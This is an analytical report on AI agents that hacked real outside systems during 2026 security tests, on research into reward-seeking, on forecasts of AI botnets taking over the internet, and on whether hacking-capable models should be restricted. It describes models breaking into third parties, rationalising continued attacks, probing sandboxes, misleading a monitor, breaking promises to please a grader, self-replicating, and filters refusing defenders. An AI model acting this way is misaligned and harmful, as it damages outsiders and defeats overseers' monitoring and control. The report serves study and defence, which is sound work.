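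The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's hacking tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain what happened. This makes the incident more direct evidence of a problem with the model than Anthropic's four are, though a security engineer might still object to giving a hacking model live access with its filters off.

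Models from Meta and Google also got into real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. The cause is therefore unlikely to have been habits peculiar to one company, though the whole industry may share bad habits in testing, training or both.

### Anthropic's two accounts

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." The harness is the software that runs the model in a test. The company pointed out that the models had been told they were offline, and that hacking exercises often include realistic details. It thought the models had concluded, "arguably reasonably," that the real systems were simulated. But it conceded that Opus 4.7 had carried on after recognising that its target was real, and that Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that would probably have alerted a human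 player.

The July account fit the security view well. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar wrote that the lessons were the same as in the OpenAI case, which he had described as more about containment than about an attacker. TechSpot later quoted Anthropic as admitting to both a "failure of operational security" and models that were not "perfectly aligned."

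On 9 September, Anthropic published a much longer alignment assessment that departed further from the July account. It found two kinds of misalignment in the models: biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said its July claims about what the models believed had been too strong, because they relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

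Each incident involved a single model that was still trying to solve its exercise. Safety researchers also fear that models will coordinate with other agents or try to hide what they have done. None of these models did either, unlike the OpenAI agents that falsified records. Anthropic regards the incidents as more severe cases of known problems, but says the break-ins would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

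In its July account, Anthropic took some comfort that the newest of the three models, a research model, had stopped by itself. In September it studied the model more closely, rerunning it repeatedly from the moment when it had recognised the real company, for up to ten actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5 percent of the reruns. If it had the same 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every later stretch of ten actions, independent of earlier stretches, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time. But Anthropic thinks the model's decisions may be strongly linked, in which case it might have gone on indefinitely.

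### Was it an honest mistake?

The case for an honest mistake is weakest for Mythos 5. Early on, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay," but then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of these results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly done so about 1 percent of the time during the incident.

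That comparison probably overstates the bias, because the fresh copies hadn't seen the whole exercise, in which the organisers said there was no internet. A human player told the same thing would also have some reason to discount signs of a real network.

A second experiment is more convincing. Anthropic went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, edited the transcript to include stronger evidence that the internet was real, and let the model continue. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent without the added evidence, but it still went ahead in about 45 percent, the same as before. If it had attacked mainly because it mistakenly thought the target wasn't real, correcting that mistake should have made more of a difference.

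But the model did behave differently when told the target was real. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never completed the upload by its original route, though in 22 percent of these reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Mythos 5 seems to have needed near certainty that the host was real before it would stop, when the possibility of attacking strangers should have been enough.

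Anthropic also checked the model's internal activity for signs of doubt that its surroundings were simulated. The model called them simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of those, one tool that translates internal activity into words produced a hint that the surroundings were real. Such tools can produce false output, so Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company as real but treated the attack as allowed. In reruns, it took some action against the company's site about 69 percent of the time, and further evidence that the company was real hardly changed that rate. A banner on the site prohibiting access cut the rate to about 23 percent, and most of the remaining actions were harmless browsing. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

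This is partly a failure of test design, since the original instructions never said which systems were off limits. In July, Anthropic thought that clear limits in the prompt would probably have kept the models off the internet. Its later experiments give some reason to doubt that. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder about permitted systems was the last thing it had read, but 40 percent of the time when the same reminder came three turns earlier. The incident lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so limits stated at the beginning might have had little effect by the end.

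Letting the model quit might have worked better. Anthropic reran the research model with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model then gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up but couldn't. Neither change involves the network or the model's training, which suggests that the choice between containment and alignment is too narrow, because a badly written exercise can also push a model towards harm.

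### Would a better-trained model have stopped?

Anthropic replayed decision points from three of the incidents with nine of its models. At the point where Mythos 5 had originally committed to its plan, it held back in about 23 percent of reruns. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, held back in about 85 percent, and Opus 5 always did. But in the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 did about 85 percent of the time. These results are a rough guide because the replays covered only a single turn and each model had to continue from another model's actions.

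Anthropic also built simulated tests and ran eight of the models in them from the start. One was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82 percent of runs. Mythos 5.1 did so in 33 percent, Opus 5 in 31 percent and Sonnet 5 in 12 percent. In another set of non-hacking tasks, a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to in 59 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's figures show Sonnet 4.6 trying more often than Mythos 5, in 70 percent of runs, although Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than its other public models in all the simulations.

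Some models stopped much more often than others even though they all faced the same kind of bad test, so the test can't be the whole explanation. The percentages themselves are less reliable, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. In the hacking exercise, the models that did severe harm also always wrote, correctly, that something about the situation was fake.

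The models also differ in more than alignment. For a cleaner comparison, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from halfway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with more exercises that teach a model to respect limits. In some of these, the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic then tested the versions in simulated scenarios and scored their reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The halfway version averaged about 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with extra alignment training about 2.8. This is good evidence that training affects the bias, although a model did the scoring and the experiment didn't measure break-ins.

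When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it made one candidate with early versions of these exercises and one without. The candidate without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic was also unsure of the exercises' quality and had weak evidence that they made models lazy. It released the more usable candidate, and now calls removing the exercises a mistake. OpenAI made a similar decision in June when it let its test continue. Both companies accepted a risk that looked small at the time in return for something useful, but Anthropic's risk was in the training rather than the network.

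### Would a better test have held?

Sealing the tests off from the internet would almost certainly have prevented the four Anthropic incidents, because the models used an open connection and fairly basic hacking techniques. But the incidents don't show that a sealed test would contain a model that was trying hard to get out, since these models were never in one. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, did get past some network controls.

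Misaligned reasoning can also weaken monitoring, which is part of containment. Anthropic gave the transcripts to an AI monitor that reviews agents' work afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

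OpenAI's new monitor would have worked in July because the agents involved often wrote openly about cheating. Mythos 5, by contrast, wrote a plausible excuse. Anthropic says its newer monitors, which can halt a run when a model probes its sandbox, reliably caught the behaviour in Anthropic's own incidents.

### Experiments on where the behaviour comes from

The safety researchers' claim that reinforcement learning teaches models to pursue high scores is hard to test, because a model whose goal is a high score will behave identically to one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The grader is the program that scores the model's work.

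*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the two. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one experiment, one copy learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones, while the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared what they did.

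Let *R* be the share of tasks in which a copy uses some style *f*. The basic measure is

gap = *R*(grader wants *f*, users want the opposite) − *R*(grader wants the opposite, users want *f*)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents give users the opposite preference because, if they mentioned only the grader, a helpful model might assume that users wanted the same thing, and its behaviour would not show whom it was trying to please. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

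They then applied it to OpenAI's o3 model, using versions saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. As the run progressed, the model increasingly sided with the grader over both users and OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, its preference between them changed much less. So the training had specifically increased the grader's influence.

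In the most striking result, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership preferred honesty. It did so 9 percent of the time after learning the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions.

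Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. A version trained to cheat on tests was far more responsive to the grader than the ordinary version, with an average gap of 86 points compared with 33. Anthropic found something similar in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of its eight ordinary models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 trained in environments that encouraged cheating attacked in 38 percent of runs.

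These results fit METR's finding that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They don't show that the same process produced the July agents, because Højmark and colleagues didn't study the models involved. They also don't show how much of the effect would remain after safety training. And the effect may not occur with all reinforcement learning. In December, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear, though this was one person's course project.

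In its own training records, Anthropic found mild biased reasoning in roughly 2 to 4 percent of episodes. The most common kind was an argument that the tests wouldn't check something. The rate didn't increase during training, so the training did not obviously reward such reasoning. Anthropic suspects that some models tried to leave their sandboxes more often than others mainly because they had learned to cheat in faulty training tasks, but it found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

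Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

Suppose, for example, that a model makes 10,000 training attempts. If they all involve one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can earn a reward thousands of times. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each specialised trick gets about 100 chances, while working out what the grader rewards can still earn a reward in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion using an earlier toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training is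 varied enough.

This is awkward for developers, because variety also makes a model useful in new situations. But a framework of this kind isn't enough to explain why a particular model attacked a particular company. To explain that, a developer would have to measure the pressures in that model's training and check that changing them changes what the model does in a faulty test.

### A test that would separate the causes

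The cleanest experiment would vary the training and the test separately. A developer would take one partly trained model and finish training it twice, once with extensive alignment training and once without, while keeping its hacking ability about the same. The developer would then run both versions many times in a copy of the faulty test from one of the incidents, and again in a repaired copy.

Suppose the ordinary version breaks into outside systems in 80 of 100 runs of the faulty test. If the aligned version does so in 75, and neither version gets out of the repaired test, the security view explains the break-ins better. If the aligned version does so in only 5, better training would usually have prevented the break-ins despite the faulty test. If the ordinary version still occasionally gets out of the repaired test, containment alone wasn't enough for that model.

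Anthropic has done parts of this. It compared different models in the same faulty tests, and it compared two ways of finishing the same model's training. But in the second comparison it measured only biased reasoning, and it didn't put either version of the model in a repaired test that it had to defeat.

The main obstacle is making the tests realistic. Nobody should rerun them against unsuspecting companies, but in a simulation the model is right to conclude that nothing is real. Testers could instead use real systems on an isolated network, with the owners' consent, and not tell the model that the owners had agreed. If the model attacked those systems, the attack could not be excused on the grounds that the model had correctly recognized a simulation.

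## Could AI agents take over the internet?

The break-ins of 2026 did limited damage, but Amodei fears that later agents could do far more. In his essay of 12 September, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet," a large set of hijacked computers under one controller. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to keep growing if AI became more powerful without guardrails (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*).

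### What the forecast claims

The period Amodei named runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027. He gave no probability and wrote only that a swarm could be capable of a takeover, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if no takeover happened.

"The entire internet" is the vaguest part of the claim. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) collected reactions from security professionals, many of them scornful. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called a complete takeover nearly impossible because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. In 1988, the Morris worm infected about 10 percent of the internet within a day, but the internet was tiny then.

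Amodei's estimate of "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage means at least $200 billion, or about 20 times the damage from NotPetya, a self-spreading program that caused more than $10 billion in damage in 2017. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that swarms could already cause many billions in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. Agents could therefore do enormous harm while controlling only a small part of the internet, which makes Amodei's damage estimate more plausible than his takeover scenario.

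### What the agents would need

Amodei didn't describe a mechanism, but a botnet of this kind would depend on at least five things:

1. Entry. The agents find ways into many kinds of system, and find new ones as owners close the old.
2. Spread. Each captured machine leads, on average, to the capture of more than one other. Otherwise the outbreak dies out.
3. Computing power. The agents get enough specialised chips to keep running.
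4. Persistence. They keep hold of machines through restarts, updates and password changes.
5. Surviving the response. They outlast the companies, network operators and police who try to shut them down.

AI agents would also need a reason to take over the internet. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and building a global botnet would have been an unlikely way to do that.

Suppose each of the five conditions has a 70 percent chance of being met by September 2027, given that the agents have met the ones before it. The chance of all five being met is then about 17 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance, the total is 59 percent, and if each has a 50 percent chance, it is 3 percent. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but they show how people who disagree only moderately about each condition can make very different forecasts.

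Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said Amodei's forecast "is not a credible warning," according to CyberScoop. Amodei hadn't explained how the agents would break in, how the botnet would persist or how it would escape law enforcement. Greg Notch of the security company Expel made a similar complaint, telling Sabin anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to show their work.

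Martin is right about the essay. Without a mechanism, nobody can tell which of the conditions Amodei expects agents to meet soon, so the dates rest on his personal judgement. That judgement has some value because he sees models before the public does, but outsiders can't check it. Amodei could have discussed the conditions in general terms without giving attackers a step-by-step plan. The missing explanation is a reason to put little weight on the forecast, but not to think it false.

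### Botnets and worms before AI

The Mirai botnet shows how far an attacker can get without AI. In 2016 it hijacked cameras, video recorders and home routers. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* reports that Mirai captured nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. If it started from one device, it doubled about every 75 minutes. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reports that it peaked at about 600,000 devices.

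Mirai's controllers used these devices to flood their targets with traffic. According to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, an attack on the hosting company OVH exceeded one terabit per second, the largest on public record at the time. Another attack hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Reddit and Netflix unreachable for most of a day.

So Mirai got into devices and spread easily, and it needed hardly any computing power because it was a simple program. But it lasted less well, shrinking to about 100,000 devices by the end of February 2017, a sixth of its peak three months earlier.

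Botnets have since grown larger. 凤凰网's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese explainer on Amodei's warning, reports that American, German and Canadian authorities acted in March 2026 against four botnets that had together infected more than 3 million devices. Their operators had launched hundreds of thousands of attacks and rented the devices to other criminals, but they did not come close to controlling the internet.

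Malware doesn't need AI to spread quickly either. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, points out that an older worm, SQL Slammer, doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine in under 10 minutes. Language models are slow by comparison, since WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello." The part of WannaCry that spreads is still circulating years after Hutchins triggered the switch that stopped it from locking up files, so a program can evidently persist for a long time without being much use to anyone.

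AI could let computer worms adapt. Older worms carry a fixed set of ways to break in, so owners can stop them by patching those flaws. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) tested a worm that chooses its approach for each target. It used an AI model that anyone can download and run on a single graphics processor. The researchers, led from the University of Toronto, ran 15 week-long trials in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines.

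On average, the worm copied itself to about 20 of the 33 machines, and patching one flaw would not have stopped it. It also took full control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines whose flaws became public only after the model's training ended, because it could read the published warnings.

But every machine in the network had at least one flaw that the worm could exploit, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The experiment is good evidence that agents can enter and spread through neglected networks. It doesn't show whether they would survive if defenders responded, because nobody was defending this network.

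### Can a model copy itself?

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, told CBS News that people could not "unplug" a frontier model once it was deployed, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, a former information security specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, disagreed. CyberScoop quotes him as saying that such models need "ultraspecialist" machines that "are functionally supercomputers" and exist essentially only in data centres. He said there was zero chance that Anthropic's most capable models could extract themselves and run in the wild.

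Tait is right if Coxon meant ordinary computers, because a hijacked camera can send traffic but can't run a frontier model. However, a model could escape its developer by moving from one data centre to another. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained full control of a computing cluster in the company's own cloud. Many companies have suitable machines, though the model would still have to find them, move very large files to them and keep the owners from noticing. That is difficult, but "zero" is too strong. But nobody has shown that a frontier model could make thousands of copies of itself.

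The closest experiment, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), used smaller models. It tested whether open models could break into a test server, copy themselves onto it and start running there. The best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33 percent of the runs in which it didn't refuse, using a single data-centre processor. In one demonstration, it copied itself in a chain across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, making three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

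Air and colleagues, from the research group Palisade, also tested Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded in 81 percent of the runs that it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6 percent. The results show that the skills needed for copying are improving very fast. But both were copying an open Qwen model, because they had no access to their own weights, so the results don't show that Claude could have escaped from Anthropic.

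The targets were also easy. Each server had one simple flaw and no defences, and the agent had its address. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding hackable servers with suitable processors. A swarm that doubled every hour, roughly the time each copy takes, would pass a thousand copies in about 10 hours, but only if it could find a thousand such servers.

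Agents therefore face a trade-off between ability and independence. If they stay on their developer's machines, they can use a frontier model, but the developer can switch them off. That probably happened on 12 July, when most of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at once. If they run on a smaller open model, no developer can switch them off, but they are less capable. Coxon's scenario requires agents with both top ability and independence.

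The trade-off gets easier as open models improve. In Palisade's tests, a Qwen model that runs on two processors did better than the frontier models of mid-2025. A swarm using open models might reach the same level of ability as one using the best private models, just later. By then, though, defenders should have had access to the better models for some time.

### The cost of thinking

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute objects to the forecast on grounds of cost. Mirai's cameras cost its controllers nothing, but Lee argues that running an AI botnet's models costs money. If the agents use a commercial model, the provider meters and logs what they do and can cut them off. If they use an open model, somebody has to pay for the processors and electricity. Lee told Sabin that this is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet."

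Nobody has published what the Hugging Face attack cost to run, but it is possible to make a rough estimate for a larger botnet. Let *N* be the number of hijacked devices, *k* the number that one processor can direct, and *p* the hourly rent for a processor. A month has about 720 hours, so:

monthly cost = (*N* / *k*) × *p* × 720

Take *N* as 600,000, Mirai's peak, and *p* as $1 to $2, the price that Air and colleagues give for a processor able to run the smaller models they tested. The value of *k* is a guess, and it makes an enormous difference:

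| Devices per processor (assumed) | Processors needed | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600,000 | $432 million to $864 million |
| 100 | 6,000 | $4.3 million to $8.6 million |
| 10,000 | 60 | $43,000 to $86,000 |

The limit Lee describes is very tight if every hijacked camera needs its own agent, but a camera that only sends traffic doesn't need one. A few agents could plan the operation, use ordinary malicious software to spread it, and rewrite that software when defenders responded. The agents' workload would then depend on how often they had to find a new way in, rather than on how many devices they controlled.

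Finding a way into a company is more expensive. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview took over an entire simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. MalwareTech puts the cost at roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success, more than enough for a criminal to hire several people. At that price, taking over 10,000 such networks would cost between $80 million and $420 million.

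That total assumes networks as weak as the simulated one, which was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders. Attacking well-defended networks would cost more, but better or cheaper models would lower the cost. If the cost per success fell to a tenth, the total would be $8 million to $42 million, which some criminal groups and most governments could afford.

Rogue agents would start with no money, so they would probably have to steal their computing power. Guan and colleagues designed their worm to do this, and argue that each new infection would then cost the attacker nothing. They have only partly tested the idea. In the main experiment, all the worm's copies used shared processors that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

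An agent that steals processors also risks being noticed by their owners. People rarely check what their camera is doing, but a company that pays for data-centre processors has good reason to ask why they are busy. Palisade lists unusual processor use among the signs that could give such an agent away, though heavy use is normal at AI companies.

Lee's argument is therefore strong when applied to a huge swarm in which every agent runs a powerful model, but much weaker when applied to a few agents directing ordinary malware. Defenders have costs too. Fortune's sources, whom Lee cites, estimated that OpenAI's clean-up after the July attack cost between $4 million and $15 million.

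### The October flaws

Five weeks after the forecast, AI helped expose the kind of flaw that a global botnet would need. About 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP, according to a post quoted in *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Several groups using GPT-5.6 Sol found critical flaws in PHP, one of which could let an outsider take control of the computer hosting a website. Another team rediscovered that flaw in one night with a frontier model. The flaw had been in PHP for 14 years. Someone had found it in 2024, but nobody thought it was important.

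PHP's maintainers planned to release a fix on 21 October, but the news leaked more than six hours early. Amazon reported that attackers had been using the flaw since 17 October. The message board 4chan stopped accepting posts while it waited for the fix, and several other sites shut down. The Internet Archive went offline briefly and used Claude to repair its older versions of PHP. Some people called the month "Black October."

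The episode makes the first of the five conditions look much easier to meet. AI can find a way into a very large number of machines, and attackers may learn of it before most owners do. But attackers had a four-day head start and still didn't build anything like an internet-wide botnet. Mowshowitz thinks the attacks didn't grow much larger partly because of luck and partly because many people worked overnight, neither of which is guaranteed next time.

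Clubic, a French technology site, reported that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share exploited by attackers had stayed near 1.4 percent.

Recorded vulnerabilities are those that somebody has found and reported, often so that the owner can fix them. A rising count may therefore mean that software is becoming safer, but only if people fix flaws as fast as they find them, and they haven't been doing so. The count doesn't measure how many flaws remain undiscovered or how many machines have them.

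The 1.4 percent figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it is a share of a much larger total. If it applies to both years, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those from 2025. The figure also leaves out undetected attacks and gives a flaw in an obscure program the same weight as one in PHP. Neither VulnCheck figure measures progress towards a botnet, which would require counting hijacked machines and tracking how long they stay hijacked.

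### People using AI, and agents acting alone

Human attackers already use AI to run botnets. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used Google's Gemini to move a live botnet to new control servers in six minutes. He did only 11 percent of the work himself. Sabin reports that some attackers switch to open models when Claude's safeguards hinder them.

Such cases are evidence that AI can do much of the technical work, but they are weak evidence for Amodei's forecast. The criminal chose the aim and arranged for the computers and accounts that the AI used, and a rogue agent would have to do both for itself. Investigators can also follow a criminal's payments and arrest him, whereas stopping a rogue swarm would require finding every copy.

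Agents have shown little sign so far of trying to spread for their own sake. According to Britain's AI Security Institute, cited in Palisade's report, models' ability to replicate rose from 5 percent to 60 percent in its tests between 2023 and 2025, but the institute saw no spontaneous attempts. This is less comforting after the summer's break-ins, which showed that agents will attack outsiders to achieve some other goal. For example, an agent with no wish to survive might still decide that it needed more computers to finish its task.

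Based on evidence up to early December 2026, a literal takeover of the internet by AI agents looks unlikely by September 2027. No experiment or incident has combined frontier-level hacking, stolen computing power and survival against active defenders. An AI-assisted outbreak that costs tens of billions of dollars is considerably more likely, and a person would probably start it.

### What would count by March and September 2027

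Amodei's forecast is about what a swarm could do, so tests can provide evidence without waiting for a disaster. The most useful result by 12 March would come from a test on an isolated network of several hundred machines, most of them patched and all defended by people. His forecast would deserve much more weight if agents kept control of a growing share of those machines for a week, using only models they had set up on captured machines. The same would be true if an agent copied itself out of a company's systems and kept running after the company shut down the original.

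If the best models failed in that network even with large budgets, that would be evidence against the forecast. The evidence would be stronger if newer models did no better than older ones.

The forecast would gain strong support if, by 12 September, AI agents had run a botnet of more than 3 million devices without human direction and the botnet had recovered from a coordinated takedown. Such a botnet would be only a small part of the internet, but it would demonstrate the mechanism that Martin found missing. A botnet of the same size run by a criminal would not count as strong support, and neither would another doubling in recorded vulnerabilities.

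If September passes without a takeover, that alone will be weak evidence against the forecast, since a swarm may be capable of a takeover it never attempts. Companies might also have prevented the danger by slowing down, as Amodei wants. The forecast would be more clearly wrong if AI kept improving at its current speed and the strongest models, including unreleased ones, still couldn't keep control of a defended test network without borrowed computing power.

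## Should models that can hack be withheld or shared with defenders?

AI models can now find flaws like the ones in PHP. Security professionals generally want defenders to have these models, while many safety researchers want developers to withhold them.

Security experts are used to sharing. They publish tools for breaking into computers, such as Metasploit, because a company can't tell how good its defences are until somebody attacks them. Criminals use these tools too. Security experts also publish the flaws they find, usually after giving the software's owner time to repair them. Publishing flaws gives owners a reason to repair them quickly and shows other programmers what to avoid.

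Safety researchers worry more about capabilities that nobody can take back, so they would rather withhold a dangerous capability first and relax the restriction later. Programmers can patch a vulnerable web server, but no similar fix exists once the public knows how to make a dangerous pathogen.

Both habits make some sense for a model like Claude Mythos. People can fix the flaws it finds one at a time, but once a model able to find thousands more is in circulation, they can't take it back.

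### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure is the security profession's compromise between publishing a flaw immediately and keeping it secret. It usually goes like this:

1. Somebody finds a flaw and privately tells the people who maintain the software.
2. The maintainers reply, reproduce the problem and judge how serious it is. In the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), the security team advises volunteers to reply quickly, even with nothing to say yet, and to promise only deadlines they can meet.
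3. The finder and the maintainers agree on a publication date. Until then, everyone who knows about the flaw is under an embargo, a promise to keep quiet. If the maintainers do nothing, the finder may publish anyway, often after 90 days.
4. The maintainers write and test a fix, sometimes with help from companies that distribute the software or protect websites.
5. The maintainers release the fix and describe the flaw.
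6. Users install the fix.

Releasing a fix puts anyone who hasn't installed it at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. When PHP's fixes came out in October, website operators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

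AI has made finding flaws much faster. It also helps with the other steps, but those still depend on people to agree, check each other's work and get round to updating their computers.

### Anthropic's case for restriction

In April 2026, Anthropic began giving Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Techzine describes the participants as a select group of security researchers who use the model to hunt for flaws. Anthropic says it had shown the model could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software without human help.

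The case for sharing a model with defenders depends on their getting it before attackers have anything comparable. The software flaws already exist, so a head start of some months would let defenders find and repair many of them. If everybody gets the model on the same day, attackers have the advantage, because they need only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to repair every serious one and then persuade users to install the fixes.

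OpenAI has done much the same. It gave selected researchers a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, under the Daybreak initiative. In September it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

So both companies are giving some defenders access to these models. The practical disagreement is about which defenders get them, how soon, and who chooses. A company choosing partners will probably think of a large bank before the volunteer who maintains a small piece of software that the bank depends on.

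For everyone else, the companies rely on filters to block requests that look like hacking. Filters are weaker than a list of approved users because a jailbreak can get around them. In June, the US Commerce Department cited a jailbreak when it used its export-control powers, and Anthropic suspended all access to Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5 for weeks.

### Defenders locked out during an attack

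The best-known case against these filters comes from the July break-in. Hugging Face wanted to use frontier models to analyse the attack, which meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account on DeepLearning.AI's site, identifies the models Hugging Face tried to use as Claude Opus and Fable.

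Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. Running the model on its own machines also let Hugging Face keep the logs, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company.

Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, pointed out that the attacking agents had no usage restrictions while the investigators did. The agents were unrestricted because OpenAI had switched the filters off for its own test, not because criminals had found a way around them. The incident therefore shows that filters can hinder defenders, but provides little evidence of how well they stop criminals.

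Being locked out of commercial models also seems to have done Hugging Face only modest harm, since its analysis still took only hours. A smaller company without the hardware or staff to run its own model might have had to work without one. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models. It advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center likewise advises security teams to plan for being locked out.

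Some evidence suggests that the problem is wider than one incident. Alex Levinson, formerly head of security at Scale AI, and his colleagues studied requests from a cyber-defence competition held in April 2025. For some kinds of defensive task, models refused nearly 44 percent of the requests. The data are old, and Levinson thinks restrictions have tightened since, though he hasn't repeated the test.

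A simple calculation shows why the filters are hard to get right. Let *p* be the share of hacking-related requests that come from attackers. Let *H* be the extra harm from helping an attacker, compared with leaving the attacker to use the next-best tool, and *B* the extra benefit from helping a defender, measured in the same way. Blocking all such requests does more good than harm only if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

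If 1 percent of requests come from attackers, blocking is worthwhile only if helping an attacker does more than 99 times as much harm as helping a defender does good. That is possible, because one successful attack on a hospital could outweigh many useful log analyses. But the answer depends heavily on *p*, the share of requests that come from attackers, which a provider can lower by checking who its users are.

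Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, makes roughly this point in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. She accepts safeguards in principle but complains that no frontier company offered real incident responders a verified way around them. Christopher Covino of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also favours giving vetted defenders looser limits, since the provider could see serious abuse and trace an attack to the user.

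Giving vetted defenders looser limits seems the most promising compromise, but the vetting has to happen in advance, because a company that discovers an intruder can't wait days for approval. Attackers would also have reason to steal approved accounts, since they would get the same looser limits.

### Thousands of flaws, few fixes

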